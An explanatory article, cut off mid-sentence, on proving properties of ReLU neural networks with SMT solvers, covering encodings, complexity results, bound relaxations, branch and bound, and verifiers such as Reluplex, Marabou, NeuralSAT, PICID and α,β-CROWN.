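# Verifying neural networks with SMT solvers: the limits of satisfiability checking, and what optimisation, counting and sampling could add

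## How a neural network becomes a question for a solver

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot do this, because each test runs the network on only one input, and there are infinitely many others between any two tested inputs. One of the main methods of proof is to translate the network and the desired property into a logical formula and give it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers or other data has a solution.

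Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can write down a mathematical definition of recognising a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. People can specify only partial requirements. A robustness property requires that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. A safety property might require a collision-avoidance network to turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Albarghouthi is among the verification researchers who think that choosing the right property is harder than proving it.

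Early attempts used tiny networks. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes a method from 2010 that was used on networks of six nodes. *Reluplex*, also published in 2017, presented an SMT solver with built-in support for the most common kind of neuron, and much of the later work builds on the same formulation.

### Satisfiability, with and without arithmetic

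The oldest problem in this family is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)" has a solution: p true, q false, r true. The formula "(p or q) and not p and not q" has none. The abbreviation also names an answer. A solver returns SAT, together with a solution, or it returns UNSAT, meaning that no solution exists. (Logicians call a solution a "model", an unlucky word in a field where a model is usually a network.)

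An SMT formula can contain statements about numbers, arrays or strings where a SAT formula has only true-or-false variables. The symbols in those statements get their meaning from a theory, which Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define as a set of symbols together with their permitted interpretations. The theory of real arithmetic permits only one interpretation, the real numbers with the usual addition, multiplication and ordering. The formula "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10" is UNSAT modulo this theory, because no real number meets both conditions. Without the theory, the two inequalities would be unrelated claims, p and q, that could both be true.

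For neural networks the important theory is linear real arithmetic (LRA). Its basic statements have the form

c1·x1 + c2·x2 + … + cn·xn + b ≤ 0

or the same with a strict "<", where the c's and b are fixed numbers. Formulas combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not". A formula in LRA may multiply a variable by a constant but never by another variable. This sounds restrictive, and it happens to suit networks well. Training is over by the time verification starts, so the weights are constants, and only the inputs and the neuron values vary.

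In principle, a solver can also always decide whether an LRA formula is satisfiable. Albarghouthi notes that this problem is NP-complete, so the search can take very long, and that products of variables make it harder still, while functions such as the cosine make it undecidable.

### From layers to constraints

A layer of an ordinary network does two things. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and then applies an activation function to the result. The weighted sum goes into the formula as it stands, as a linear equation. The activation function needs more care. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a bend at zero, so no single linear equation describes it, but two do, one on each side of the bend. The solver therefore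 receives a choice for each ReLU with sum z and output h:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

The ReLU is active when the left-hand side of this choice holds and inactive when the right-hand side holds. At z = 0 both sides hold and give the same output, so the overlap is harmless.

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU in the network is active or inactive. Ehlers observes that fixing the pattern leaves only linear equations and inequalities. The problem is then a linear program, which standard software can solve. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines the whole encoding as a linear program plus a set of constraints of the form f = ReLU(b).

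The translation is exact, in that every run of the network corresponds to a solution of the formula and vice versa. The formula grows in proportion to the network, because each neuron and each connection adds one small piece. Convolutional layers, which image networks use heavily, need no special treatment because they are weighted sums in which many connections share a weight.

A very small network will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

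h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose its designer wants the output never to exceed 1.5. Writing z1 and z2 for the two sums inside the ReLUs, the constraints are:

```
Allowed inputs:      -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1   and   -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
Weighted sums:       z1 = x1 + x2   and   z2 = x1 - x2
First ReLU:          (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)  or  (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
Second ReLU:         (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)  or  (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
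Output:              y = h1 + h2
Forbidden outputs:   y > 1.5
```

The last line is the opposite of what the designer wants, and this is deliberate.

### Why the solver gets the negation

The designer's requirement covers every allowed input, but a solver searches for a single assignment of values. If the last line were "y ≤ 1.5", the solver could return x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and y = 0, which shows only that the network meets the requirement at one point. The user therefore negates the property, so that the solver searches for an allowed input that gives y > 1.5. SAT then means that such an input exists and the property fails, which tends to confuse newcomers. UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves the property.

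For the example, the answer is SAT. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both weighted sums equal 1, so both ReLUs are active, h1 = h2 = 1, and y = 2. The requirement is therefore false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on this input.

A looser requirement, that y never exceed 4, holds for every allowed input. When the inputs stay between −1 and 1, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 2, so neither hidden neuron can exceed 2 and their sum cannot exceed 4. The formula is therefore UNSAT when its last line is "y > 4".

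A query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition of the field's annual competition, which also describes what is forbidden, so that each specification defines a counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it reports that the property holds or that it is violated, and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property.

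Negating a property can turn one condition into several. To show that a classifier keeps the label "cat" throughout a small region around a photograph, the user has to rule out every other label, so the negated property is "dog scores at least as high as cat, or horse does, or lorry does", and so on for the remaining labels. The region is easy to express, because a limit on the change to a pixel, such as |x − c| ≤ 0.1, is two linear inequalities.

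The format of a query also matters a little. General SMT solvers read a common language called SMT-LIB, in which the query contains the entire problem. Verification tools for networks mostly read VNN-LIB, which leaves the network in a separate file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out the current version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. They explain that the network is kept separate so that a tool can verify the same file that engineers deploy, whereas SMT-LIB would require a re-encoded copy.

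### How a Boolean search and an arithmetic solver cooperate

Most SMT solvers divide the work between two components, in an arrangement called DPLL(T). DPLL is a Boolean search procedure from the early 1960s, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T is whichever theory the user needs. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) gives the standard account. The Boolean component treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, ignoring the arithmetic inside it, and looks for values that satisfy the "and"s and "or"s. Those values produce a list of inequalities that must all hold together. The arithmetic component, for LRA usually a version of the simplex algorithm from linear programming, checks whether any real numbers satisfy the list. If some do, they are the solution and the search ends. If none do, the arithmetic component returns a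 contradictory subset of the list, and the Boolean component adds a conflict clause, a rule forbidding that combination, before it continues. The search ends with UNSAT when the accumulated rules leave no choice of values.

In the example, the search might begin by making both ReLUs inactive. Then h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, so y = 0, which contradicts y > 1.5. This contradiction does not involve the inputs, and the conflict clause is short: h1 and h2 cannot both be zero. The Boolean component might next make both ReLUs active. Then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, so y > 1.5 becomes x1 > 0.75. The arithmetic component can satisfy this and the other constraints with, for instance, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The solver returns SAT and stops without examining the two patterns in which only one ReLU is active.

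Short conflict clauses matter a good deal in practice. The arithmetic component could forbid the entire list of inequalities that failed, but Nieuwenhuis and colleagues warn that such a clause may contain thousands of terms, and it would exclude almost nothing beyond that one failed attempt. Good solvers also check partial choices as the Boolean component builds them, so they can find a contradiction among the first ten inequalities before choosing the other thousand. The arithmetic component can also report inequalities that follow from those already chosen, so the Boolean component has less to guess.

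None of these refinements changes the answer. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proved that the procedure ends in failure exactly when the formula has no solution, provided the procedure meets mild conditions on how it restarts and discards learned rules. The only requirement on the theory is a method for deciding whether a list of its statements, with no "or" in it, can all hold at once.

### Sound and complete verifiers

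How far a user can trust a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. For a sound verifier, completeness means that it always reaches an answer eventually, but the definition sets no limit on how long that takes.

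A verifier can be sound but incomplete, or complete but unsound. The first kind can result from approximating the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that LRA cannot express exactly. Albarghouthi shows how to enclose the curve in boxes. For any input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. The boxes contain the true curve and many points that are not on it. If the enlarged formula is UNSAT, the real network is safe, because all of its behaviour lies inside the boxes. If the formula is SAT, the violation may be a point that the real network never reaches, so the verifier is incomplete. Szász and colleagues mention programs of the second kind, which search for violating inputs and report the property as true when they find none. Such a program never rejects a true property, so it is complete by the definition, but it may well approve a false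 one.

With ReLU networks and the exact encoding above, an SMT solver can be both sound and complete. This guarantee applies to the network as a function on the real numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that it does not automatically hold for a deployed network, which computes with rounded floating-point numbers.

### Four questions about the same constraints

The answer "SAT, for instance at (1, 0)" leaves a good deal open. The same constraints support at least four different questions.

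1. Does a failure exist? This is the satisfiability question, and for the requirement y ≤ 1.5 the answer is yes.
2. How bad is the worst failure? The designer may want to know the largest value y takes over all allowed inputs. The point (1, 0) shows that it is at least 2, and the UNSAT answer for y > 4 shows that it is at most 4. Finding the exact value is a task for optimisation modulo theories (OMT), which looks for the best solution of a formula where SMT accepts any.
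3. How much of the input space fails? The allowed inputs form a square of area 4, and y exceeds 1.5 on some part of it. That part could be a sliver or most of the square. If some inputs are likelier than others, the corresponding figure is the probability of a failure. Computing such quantities is called model counting, even where the "count" is an area or a probability.
4. What do typical failures look like? The point (1, 0) is merely where one search happened to stop, and a different order of choices could have led to another point. Sampling means drawing failures at random from the whole failing region, according to a stated distribution, so that the draws represent it.

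When a property holds, the share of inputs that violate it is zero and there are no failures to sample. The worst case is still informative because it shows how close the output comes to its limit. A wide margin leaves more room for error than a narrow one, but the solver returns UNSAT in both cases.

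## Why the yes-or-no question becomes expensive

A solver answers the satisfiability question for the two-neuron example in a few steps, but networks that are only slightly more realistic can take far longer. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark are tiny by current standards, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Ladner and colleagues note that verifying them originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

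The yes-or-no question becomes slow to answer for several reasons. The problem is hard in the worst case, the number of cases can double with each ReLU, the bounds that let a solver skip cases are often loose, and clause learning, which made SAT solvers fast, helps less with networks. Addressing one of these difficulties can leave the others in place.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

*Reluplex* stated in 2017 that deciding a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

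The theorem is right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof and repaired them. One was in the argument for membership in NP, where *Reluplex* proposed to guess a violating input and run the network on it, without showing that such an input can always be short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, and a linear program then determines whether a violating input with that activation pattern exists. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because a query takes only polynomial time when that number stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

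The proof of the other half of the theorem, hardness, encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT in a network. 3-SAT is the version of Boolean satisfiability in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The SAT ReLU benchmark in the annual competition also encodes 3-SAT this way, turning a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The neurons in Sälzer and Lange's proof give a simple way to build a network of this shape.

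Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one hidden neuron. For the clause "p or q or not r", the neuron computes

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

A clause neuron is 0 if at least one of the clause's three parts is true, and 1 if all three are false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

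This leaves a loophole, because the inputs are real numbers. At p = q = r = 1/2 the three parts add up to 1.5, the clause neuron outputs 0, and the same happens in every other clause. An unsatisfiable formula would pass. The remaining 2v neurons close the loophole. Each input x feeds a pair, ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2), whose sum is the distance between x and 1/2. Within the allowed range that distance equals 1/2 only at 0 and 1. The second output is v/2 minus the sum of all these distances, so it is positive as soon as any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query asks for a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. (The second gap in the *Reluplex* proof was here: its neurons for this job accepted every value between 0 and 1.)

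The query is then SAT exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that answered every such query quickly could also solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly. Simplifying the network does not help much. The construction needs only one hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

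The competition uses the benchmark to catch bugs. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the right answers are known in advance. The largest formulas have 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, which gives up to 700 hidden neurons.

### Patterns and regions

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n activation patterns, but a solver can usually rule some out before it starts searching. A ReLU is stable if the solver's bounds show that its weighted sum keeps the same sign over all allowed inputs, and unstable otherwise. The solver has to choose between active and inactive only for the unstable ReLUs. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that for any exact verifier that makes these choices one by one, the number of subproblems grows as 2^U in the worst case, where U is the number of unstable ReLUs. Each ReLU that the verifier stabilises therefore halves the worst case.

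Most patterns contain no inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the input plane. If m such lines lie in general position, they divide the plane into 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, one for each pattern that occurs. Two lines make four regions, so the running example reaches all of its 2^2 patterns. But ten lines make only 56 regions, compared with 1,024 possible patterns, and a hundred lines make 5,051, compared with roughly 10^30.

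Deeper networks are more complicated, because the boundaries of later neurons bend wherever they meet those of earlier ones. With specially chosen weights, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked what happens with ordinary weights. For a network with N neurons, d inputs (d no larger than N) and random weights, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most

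(T·N)^d / d!

where T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. The depth does not appear in the formula. They then trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2, as the theory predicts for two dimensions, and changed little during training. It stayed small even when they trained networks to memorise random data, a task on which extra regions should help.

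An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10^90 patterns, while 300^5/5! is about 20 billion. The second figure is only a rough guide, because it sets T to 1 and applies a result about random weights to a trained network. Even 20 billion linear programs are too many to solve one at a time.

The saving disappears as the number of inputs grows. When a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's bound returns to 2^N. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that range from a single input to 1.2 million. An ordinary small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

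A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on input dimension in general either. Listing all regions of a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer takes time of roughly n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this naive method is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. It also shows that verifying a deep network can be NP-hard even when the network has only one input. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's finding, which concerns the average over weights rather than the worst case.

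### Loose bounds and the splits they cause

A practical solver computes an upper bound on the output over many regions at once, so that it may not have to check each region separately. If the bound rules out a violation, the solver discards all of those regions. The tighter the bound, the more often this works.

Suppose the designer of the running example now asks for y ≤ 2.5. The property holds, since the largest value y reaches is 2. To prove it, the solver has to show that y > 2.5 is impossible.

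Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In the example, it gives the earlier bound, y ≤ 4, which is too loose to rule out values above 2.5.

A tighter method keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. If a weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Ehlers replaces the ReLU by three linear inequalities:

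h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, they enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the true ReLU. Replacing an exact constraint by a larger and simpler set like this is called a relaxation, and this one is the triangle relaxation. In the example both weighted sums lie between l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

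y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound has improved from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. The slack comes from points such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where each neuron outputs 1 but the triangles allow up to 1.5.

The solver now has to split. It picks a ReLU, considers the active and inactive cases separately, and computes a new bound for each. This is branch and bound, and for the example it produces the following tree:

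```
All allowed inputs            y ≤ 3    undecided
|-- h1 inactive               y ≤ 2    closed
`-- h1 active                 y ≤ 3    undecided
    |-- h2 active             y ≤ 2    closed
    `-- h2 inactive           y ≤ 2    closed
```

If h1 is inactive, only h2 contributes, and it cannot exceed 2. If h1 is active, then h1 = x1 + x2, but the triangle around h2 still allows y = 3 at the corner x1 = x2 = 1. Splitting on h2 removes that triangle. With both ReLUs active, y = 2·x1, and with only the first active, y = x1 + x2, so y cannot exceed 2 in either case. The proof has three leaves rather than one for each of the four activation patterns, because the bound closed the case where h1 is inactive without a split on h2. On a large network, nearly all of the saving comes from closing cases early in this way.

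Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For the easier requirement y ≤ 3, the triangle relaxation succeeds at the root, while interval arithmetic would still need three leaves. Ehlers also describes tightening the triangles by adding the forbidden output to the relaxation and solving linear programs for the smallest and largest value of each neuron. In the example, y > 2.5 together with y ≤ x1 + 2 forces x1 > 0.5. Both weighted sums must then be above −0.5, so the triangles shrink and the upper bound on y becomes 2.4. This contradicts y > 2.5 and proves the property without a split. Each round of tightening requires two linear programs per neuron, which is fast for the two neurons here but slow for a network with fifty thousand.

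The triangle relaxation is weak because it treats each neuron separately. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built families of queries that exploit this. In one family, pairs of neurons receive the same sum s plus different constants, and the network uses the difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c. This difference is never negative, but when s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 and the triangle relaxation gives −0.25. These errors accumulate when a network sums many such pairs.

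Depth makes this worse because a loose range for one layer becomes the starting range for the next. Troxell and colleagues found that on 16 of the 90 queries in a standard handwritten-digit benchmark, the gap between the interval bound and the smallest margin found by sampling was at least 200,000 times the size of that margin. The solver has to make a great many splits before a bound that loose can close any branch of the search.

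### Why clause learning gains less

SAT solvers face exponentially many cases too, but they routinely solve formulas from hardware and software verification with millions of variables. Clause learning, which adds a conflict clause after each failure, explains much of this success. It works well on circuits because each gate has a few inputs and the solver can trace a contradiction back through a handful of them. Following the consequences of a choice also takes very little computation, because the solver only has to look up clauses.

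The Boolean component can deduce much less on its own from a ReLU network. The original formula contains one free choice per ReLU and no clause linking two of these choices. Only the arithmetic constraints link neurons, so the solver has to compute bounds or solve a linear program to deduce how one choice restricts another. Ehlers's solver, for example, calls a linear programming solver whenever the Boolean component is about to branch. Most layers are also dense, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so a contradiction can depend on a great many neurons.

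In the tree above, for example, the solver learns the clause "h1 and h2 are not both active" from the leaf where both ReLUs are active. The clause includes every choice on the path to that leaf, so it rules out only that leaf, which the search would never have revisited anyway. To save any work, the clause would have to leave out one of those choices.

Finding such a shorter clause takes further arithmetic. Ehlers uses elastic filtering, which first loosens every constraint from an activation choice. It then solves a linear program to find the smallest total loosening that removes the contradiction, makes the most-loosened constraint strict again, and repeats. The constraints made strict by the end are enough to cause the contradiction. Each round requires solving another linear program. *DeepCDCL* (2024) moves this work to a separate thread so that the main search need not wait. *PICID*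 (2025) obtains its clauses from the proof that the solver produces whenever it closes a case, and drops the steps that the proof does not need.

Conflicts may be shorter than the argument about dense layers suggests. Ehlers remarks that they often involve relatively few neurons. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports learned clauses averaging 16 choices on a network of 62,464 neurons, and points out that a clause of that length excludes 2^62,448 patterns. That is only one pattern in 65,536, and most patterns in so large a network contain no inputs anyway. Still, the paper credits clause learning for its solver's advantage on large networks over Marabou, the successor to *Reluplex*, although Marabou did better on small ones. The time spent on arithmetic is therefore a firmer explanation for the modest gains than the length of the clauses.

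### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

NP-completeness might have little bearing on networks in use, because nobody trains a network to encode a logic puzzle. The hard examples may depend on weights being exactly 1/2 and 1, in which case any small disturbance would make them easy. The simplex algorithm behaves similarly, in that it is slow on contrived linear programs but fast once random noise disturbs the numbers.

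*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea mathematically. The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian encodes a formula with m clauses in a one-hidden-layer network whose largest output is exactly (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. The largest output is then m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the other kind. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side, which grows with the number of clauses.

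Suppose we add independent random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005). The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this level it almost always stays below the margin, and the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). The noisy network is therefore as hard to verify as the original. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every network.

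This result shows that hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. As Soltanalian says, it does not show that typical trained networks are hard, because the theorem lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added. Measurements are needed to find out whether typical networks are hard.

Early evidence suggests that unstable ReLUs make queries slow. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared digit classifiers using an exact method that represents each ReLU's side with a 0-or-1 variable. Two of the networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but one was trained to keep a provable bound on its errors low and the other was trained on adversarially altered images. Queries took 3.5 seconds on average for the first network and about a hundred times as long for the second. Across networks, query time followed the number of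 unstable ReLUs more closely than the total number of ReLUs. The first network had about 121 unstable ReLUs per query, enough for 10^36 patterns, so the solver must have ruled out almost all of them without checking each one.

A correlation of this kind could have other causes, since training changes many things at once. The Relusplitter benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, is closer to a controlled experiment. It rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable but the network still computes the same function. Whether the property holds doesn't change, but verifying it becomes harder.

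Even so, counting unstable ReLUs is not enough to predict which queries will time out. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 queries that they had built to be provably robust, along with 120 from two older benchmarks, and measured several features of each query. One was the effective gradient dimension, which estimates how many inputs the result really depends on. It is near 1 if a single input matters and near r if r inputs matter equally. When this number was small, the share of unstable ReLUs had little effect on timeouts. At the other end, seven image queries with values above 1,000 each defeated at least three of the five verifiers. The looseness of the bounds mattered separately. In one family of queries the output depended on the inputs in a very simple way, with hardly any variation between regions, and verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds got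 worse. (A small margin between the output and its limit also makes a query harder.)

Training can reduce these difficulties without removing them. The 2026 competition included networks trained specifically to make their robustness provable. Before selecting queries, the benchmark's author ran the leading verifier on 10,000 robustness queries for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 timed out. The rates varied with the width of the network and with the radius, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

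| Images and radius | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Extra width roughly doubled the timeouts in two of the three rows and made no difference in the third. On CIFAR-10, the larger radius produced far fewer timeouts, even though a larger region should leave more ReLUs unstable. This is probably because each network was trained for its own radius, and training for the larger one made the networks behave more simply. The simpler behaviour also reduced accuracy. The two networks trained for 8/255 classified about 58 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with about 84 per cent for the two trained for 2/255.

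## How specialised solvers search, and how far they reach

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks could take days in 2017 but is now routine. At the latest competition, in Lisbon in July 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries about them. Ladner and colleagues report that one of the tools, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 46 queries. Computers have become faster since 2017, but solvers also search differently.

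### From general solvers to Reluplex and Marabou

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella's 2010 method for networks of six nodes relied on a general-purpose solver. They enclosed each sigmoid curve in boxes and shrank the boxes whenever the solver returned a violation that the real network could not produce.

General solvers have improved a great deal since then but still do poorly on neural networks. *PICID* cites earlier work in which they handled only a few dozen neurons, and mentions preliminary runs in which cvc5, a leading SMT solver, solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours. A general solver treats each ReLU as an ordinary "or", and its arithmetic component can do little with the ReLU until the Boolean component has chosen one of its two cases.

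Reluplex postpones the choice between treating a ReLU as active or inactive. It extends the simplex algorithm, which keeps a tentative value for every variable and adjusts these values until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex treats the sum z and the output h of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate h = max(0, z). Once the linear constraints hold, it finds a ReLU whose values violate this equation and changes one of them. This may break a linear constraint, in which case the simplex steps resume. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only if the violation keeps returning after several repairs.

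In the running example with the forbidden output y > 1.5, the simplex steps might first arrive at x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 1.6, h2 = 0 and y = 1.6. Every linear constraint holds, but z1 is 0, so h1 should be 0 too. Reluplex can repair this by raising z1 to 1.6. That breaks the equation z1 = x1 + x2, and moving both inputs to 0.8 restores it. The other sum, z2, is still 0, which is consistent with h2 = 0. The solver has found a real violation at (0.8, 0.8) without splitting on either ReLU.

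Repairs of this kind can find a solution but cannot show that none exists. To prove that there is no solution, Reluplex tightens the bounds on its variables and splits into cases on the ReLUs that keep failing, until the linear constraints contradict each other in every remaining case. This settled most of the properties that *Reluplex* tested on the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any network verified before.

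Marabou keeps this approach, computes bounds faster, and can divide one query among several processors. It also measures the total disagreement between the pairs of values, known as the sum of infeasibilities, and searches for an assignment that brings it to zero. (In the example, the sum was 1.6 before the repair.) *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marabou also uses this sum to choose its splits, by picking the ReLU with the greatest estimated effect on it.

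### Clause learning from bounds and from proofs

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, follows the DPLL(T) design more closely, with one Boolean variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. Each time the solver sets one of these variables, its theory component computes bounds on the other neurons. These bounds may determine whether another ReLU is active, or they may rule out the forbidden output, in which case the solver learns a clause and backtracks.

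NeuralSAT differs from a textbook SMT solver in how it computes bounds. It mostly uses a relaxation, whereas Reluplex runs an exact simplex procedure. A relaxation takes far less time to compute, but it can miss contradictions that an exact procedure would find, so the solver may have to split further.

PICID instead uses a standard interface to connect CaDiCaL, a modern general-purpose SAT solver, to Marabou, which serves as the theory component. CaDiCaL reports each choice and backtrack, and Marabou returns consequences, reasons and conflict clauses. Marabou also suggests the next split, using a score that combines its own heuristic with one from SAT solving.

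The conflict clauses come from proofs that a set of linear constraints is contradictory. For any such set, a version of Farkas' lemma guarantees that we can multiply each constraint by some number and add the results to get an impossible statement such as 2.5 < 2. Marabou finds these multipliers while solving, and PICID checks which of the solver's choices the sum depends on.

For the requirement y ≤ 2.5, consider the case where h1 is active and h2 is inactive. The proof that closes it is short:

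```
y  = h1 + h2      definition of the output
h2 = 0            the choice "h2 inactive"
h1 ≤ 2            follows from the input ranges
------------------------------------------------
y  ≤ 2            contradicts y > 2.5
```

The choice "h1 active" does not appear, so PICID can leave it out and learn the clause "h2 is active", which holds for every violating input. This saves almost nothing in a two-neuron network, but in a network with hundreds more ReLUs the clause would rule out every case in which h2 is inactive, whatever the states of the other ReLUs.

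*PICID* compares the tools on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 90 minutes each and no GPUs:

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing proofs | 40 | 82 | 122 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 137 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 155 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 180 |

On the properties that all the tools proved, Marabou took an average of 522 seconds, PICID 226, the 16-core version 128 and NeuralSAT 49. Clause learning helps Marabou with proofs but is less reliable for finding violations. On a set of digit classifiers, PICID found 25 violations on a single core, while the proof-writing version of Marabou found 36.

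PICID avoids the approximate bounding methods that make NeuralSAT fast, because turning their results into detailed proofs is difficult. This lets a separate program check almost everything that PICID proves. Across four benchmarks, the 16-core version wrote 544 proofs. The checker ran out of time or memory on 12 of them and accepted 527 of the other 532, or 99 per cent. Of the remaining five, three had gaps and two were invalid.

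### Bound propagation on GPUs

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, has been the most successful verifier of the past two years. It is built around a fast method for bounding a network's output rather than a SAT solver, and it splits into cases only when the bound is too loose to settle the query.

The solver begins with an attack, which starts from an allowed input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. This is often enough to produce a SAT answer. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks, and the attack alone found every violation the tool reported.

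If the attack fails, the program computes bounds by working backwards from the output. To get the earlier bound on the running example, y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, it replaces each h by the straight line above it, z/2 + 1, then replaces each z by its formula in the inputs, and takes the largest value over the allowed square. The program doesn't need to solve a linear program, and almost all the work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast.

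Lower bounds leave some freedom. For any number α between 0 and 1, the line αz lies on or below ReLU(z), so in the example

y ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2).

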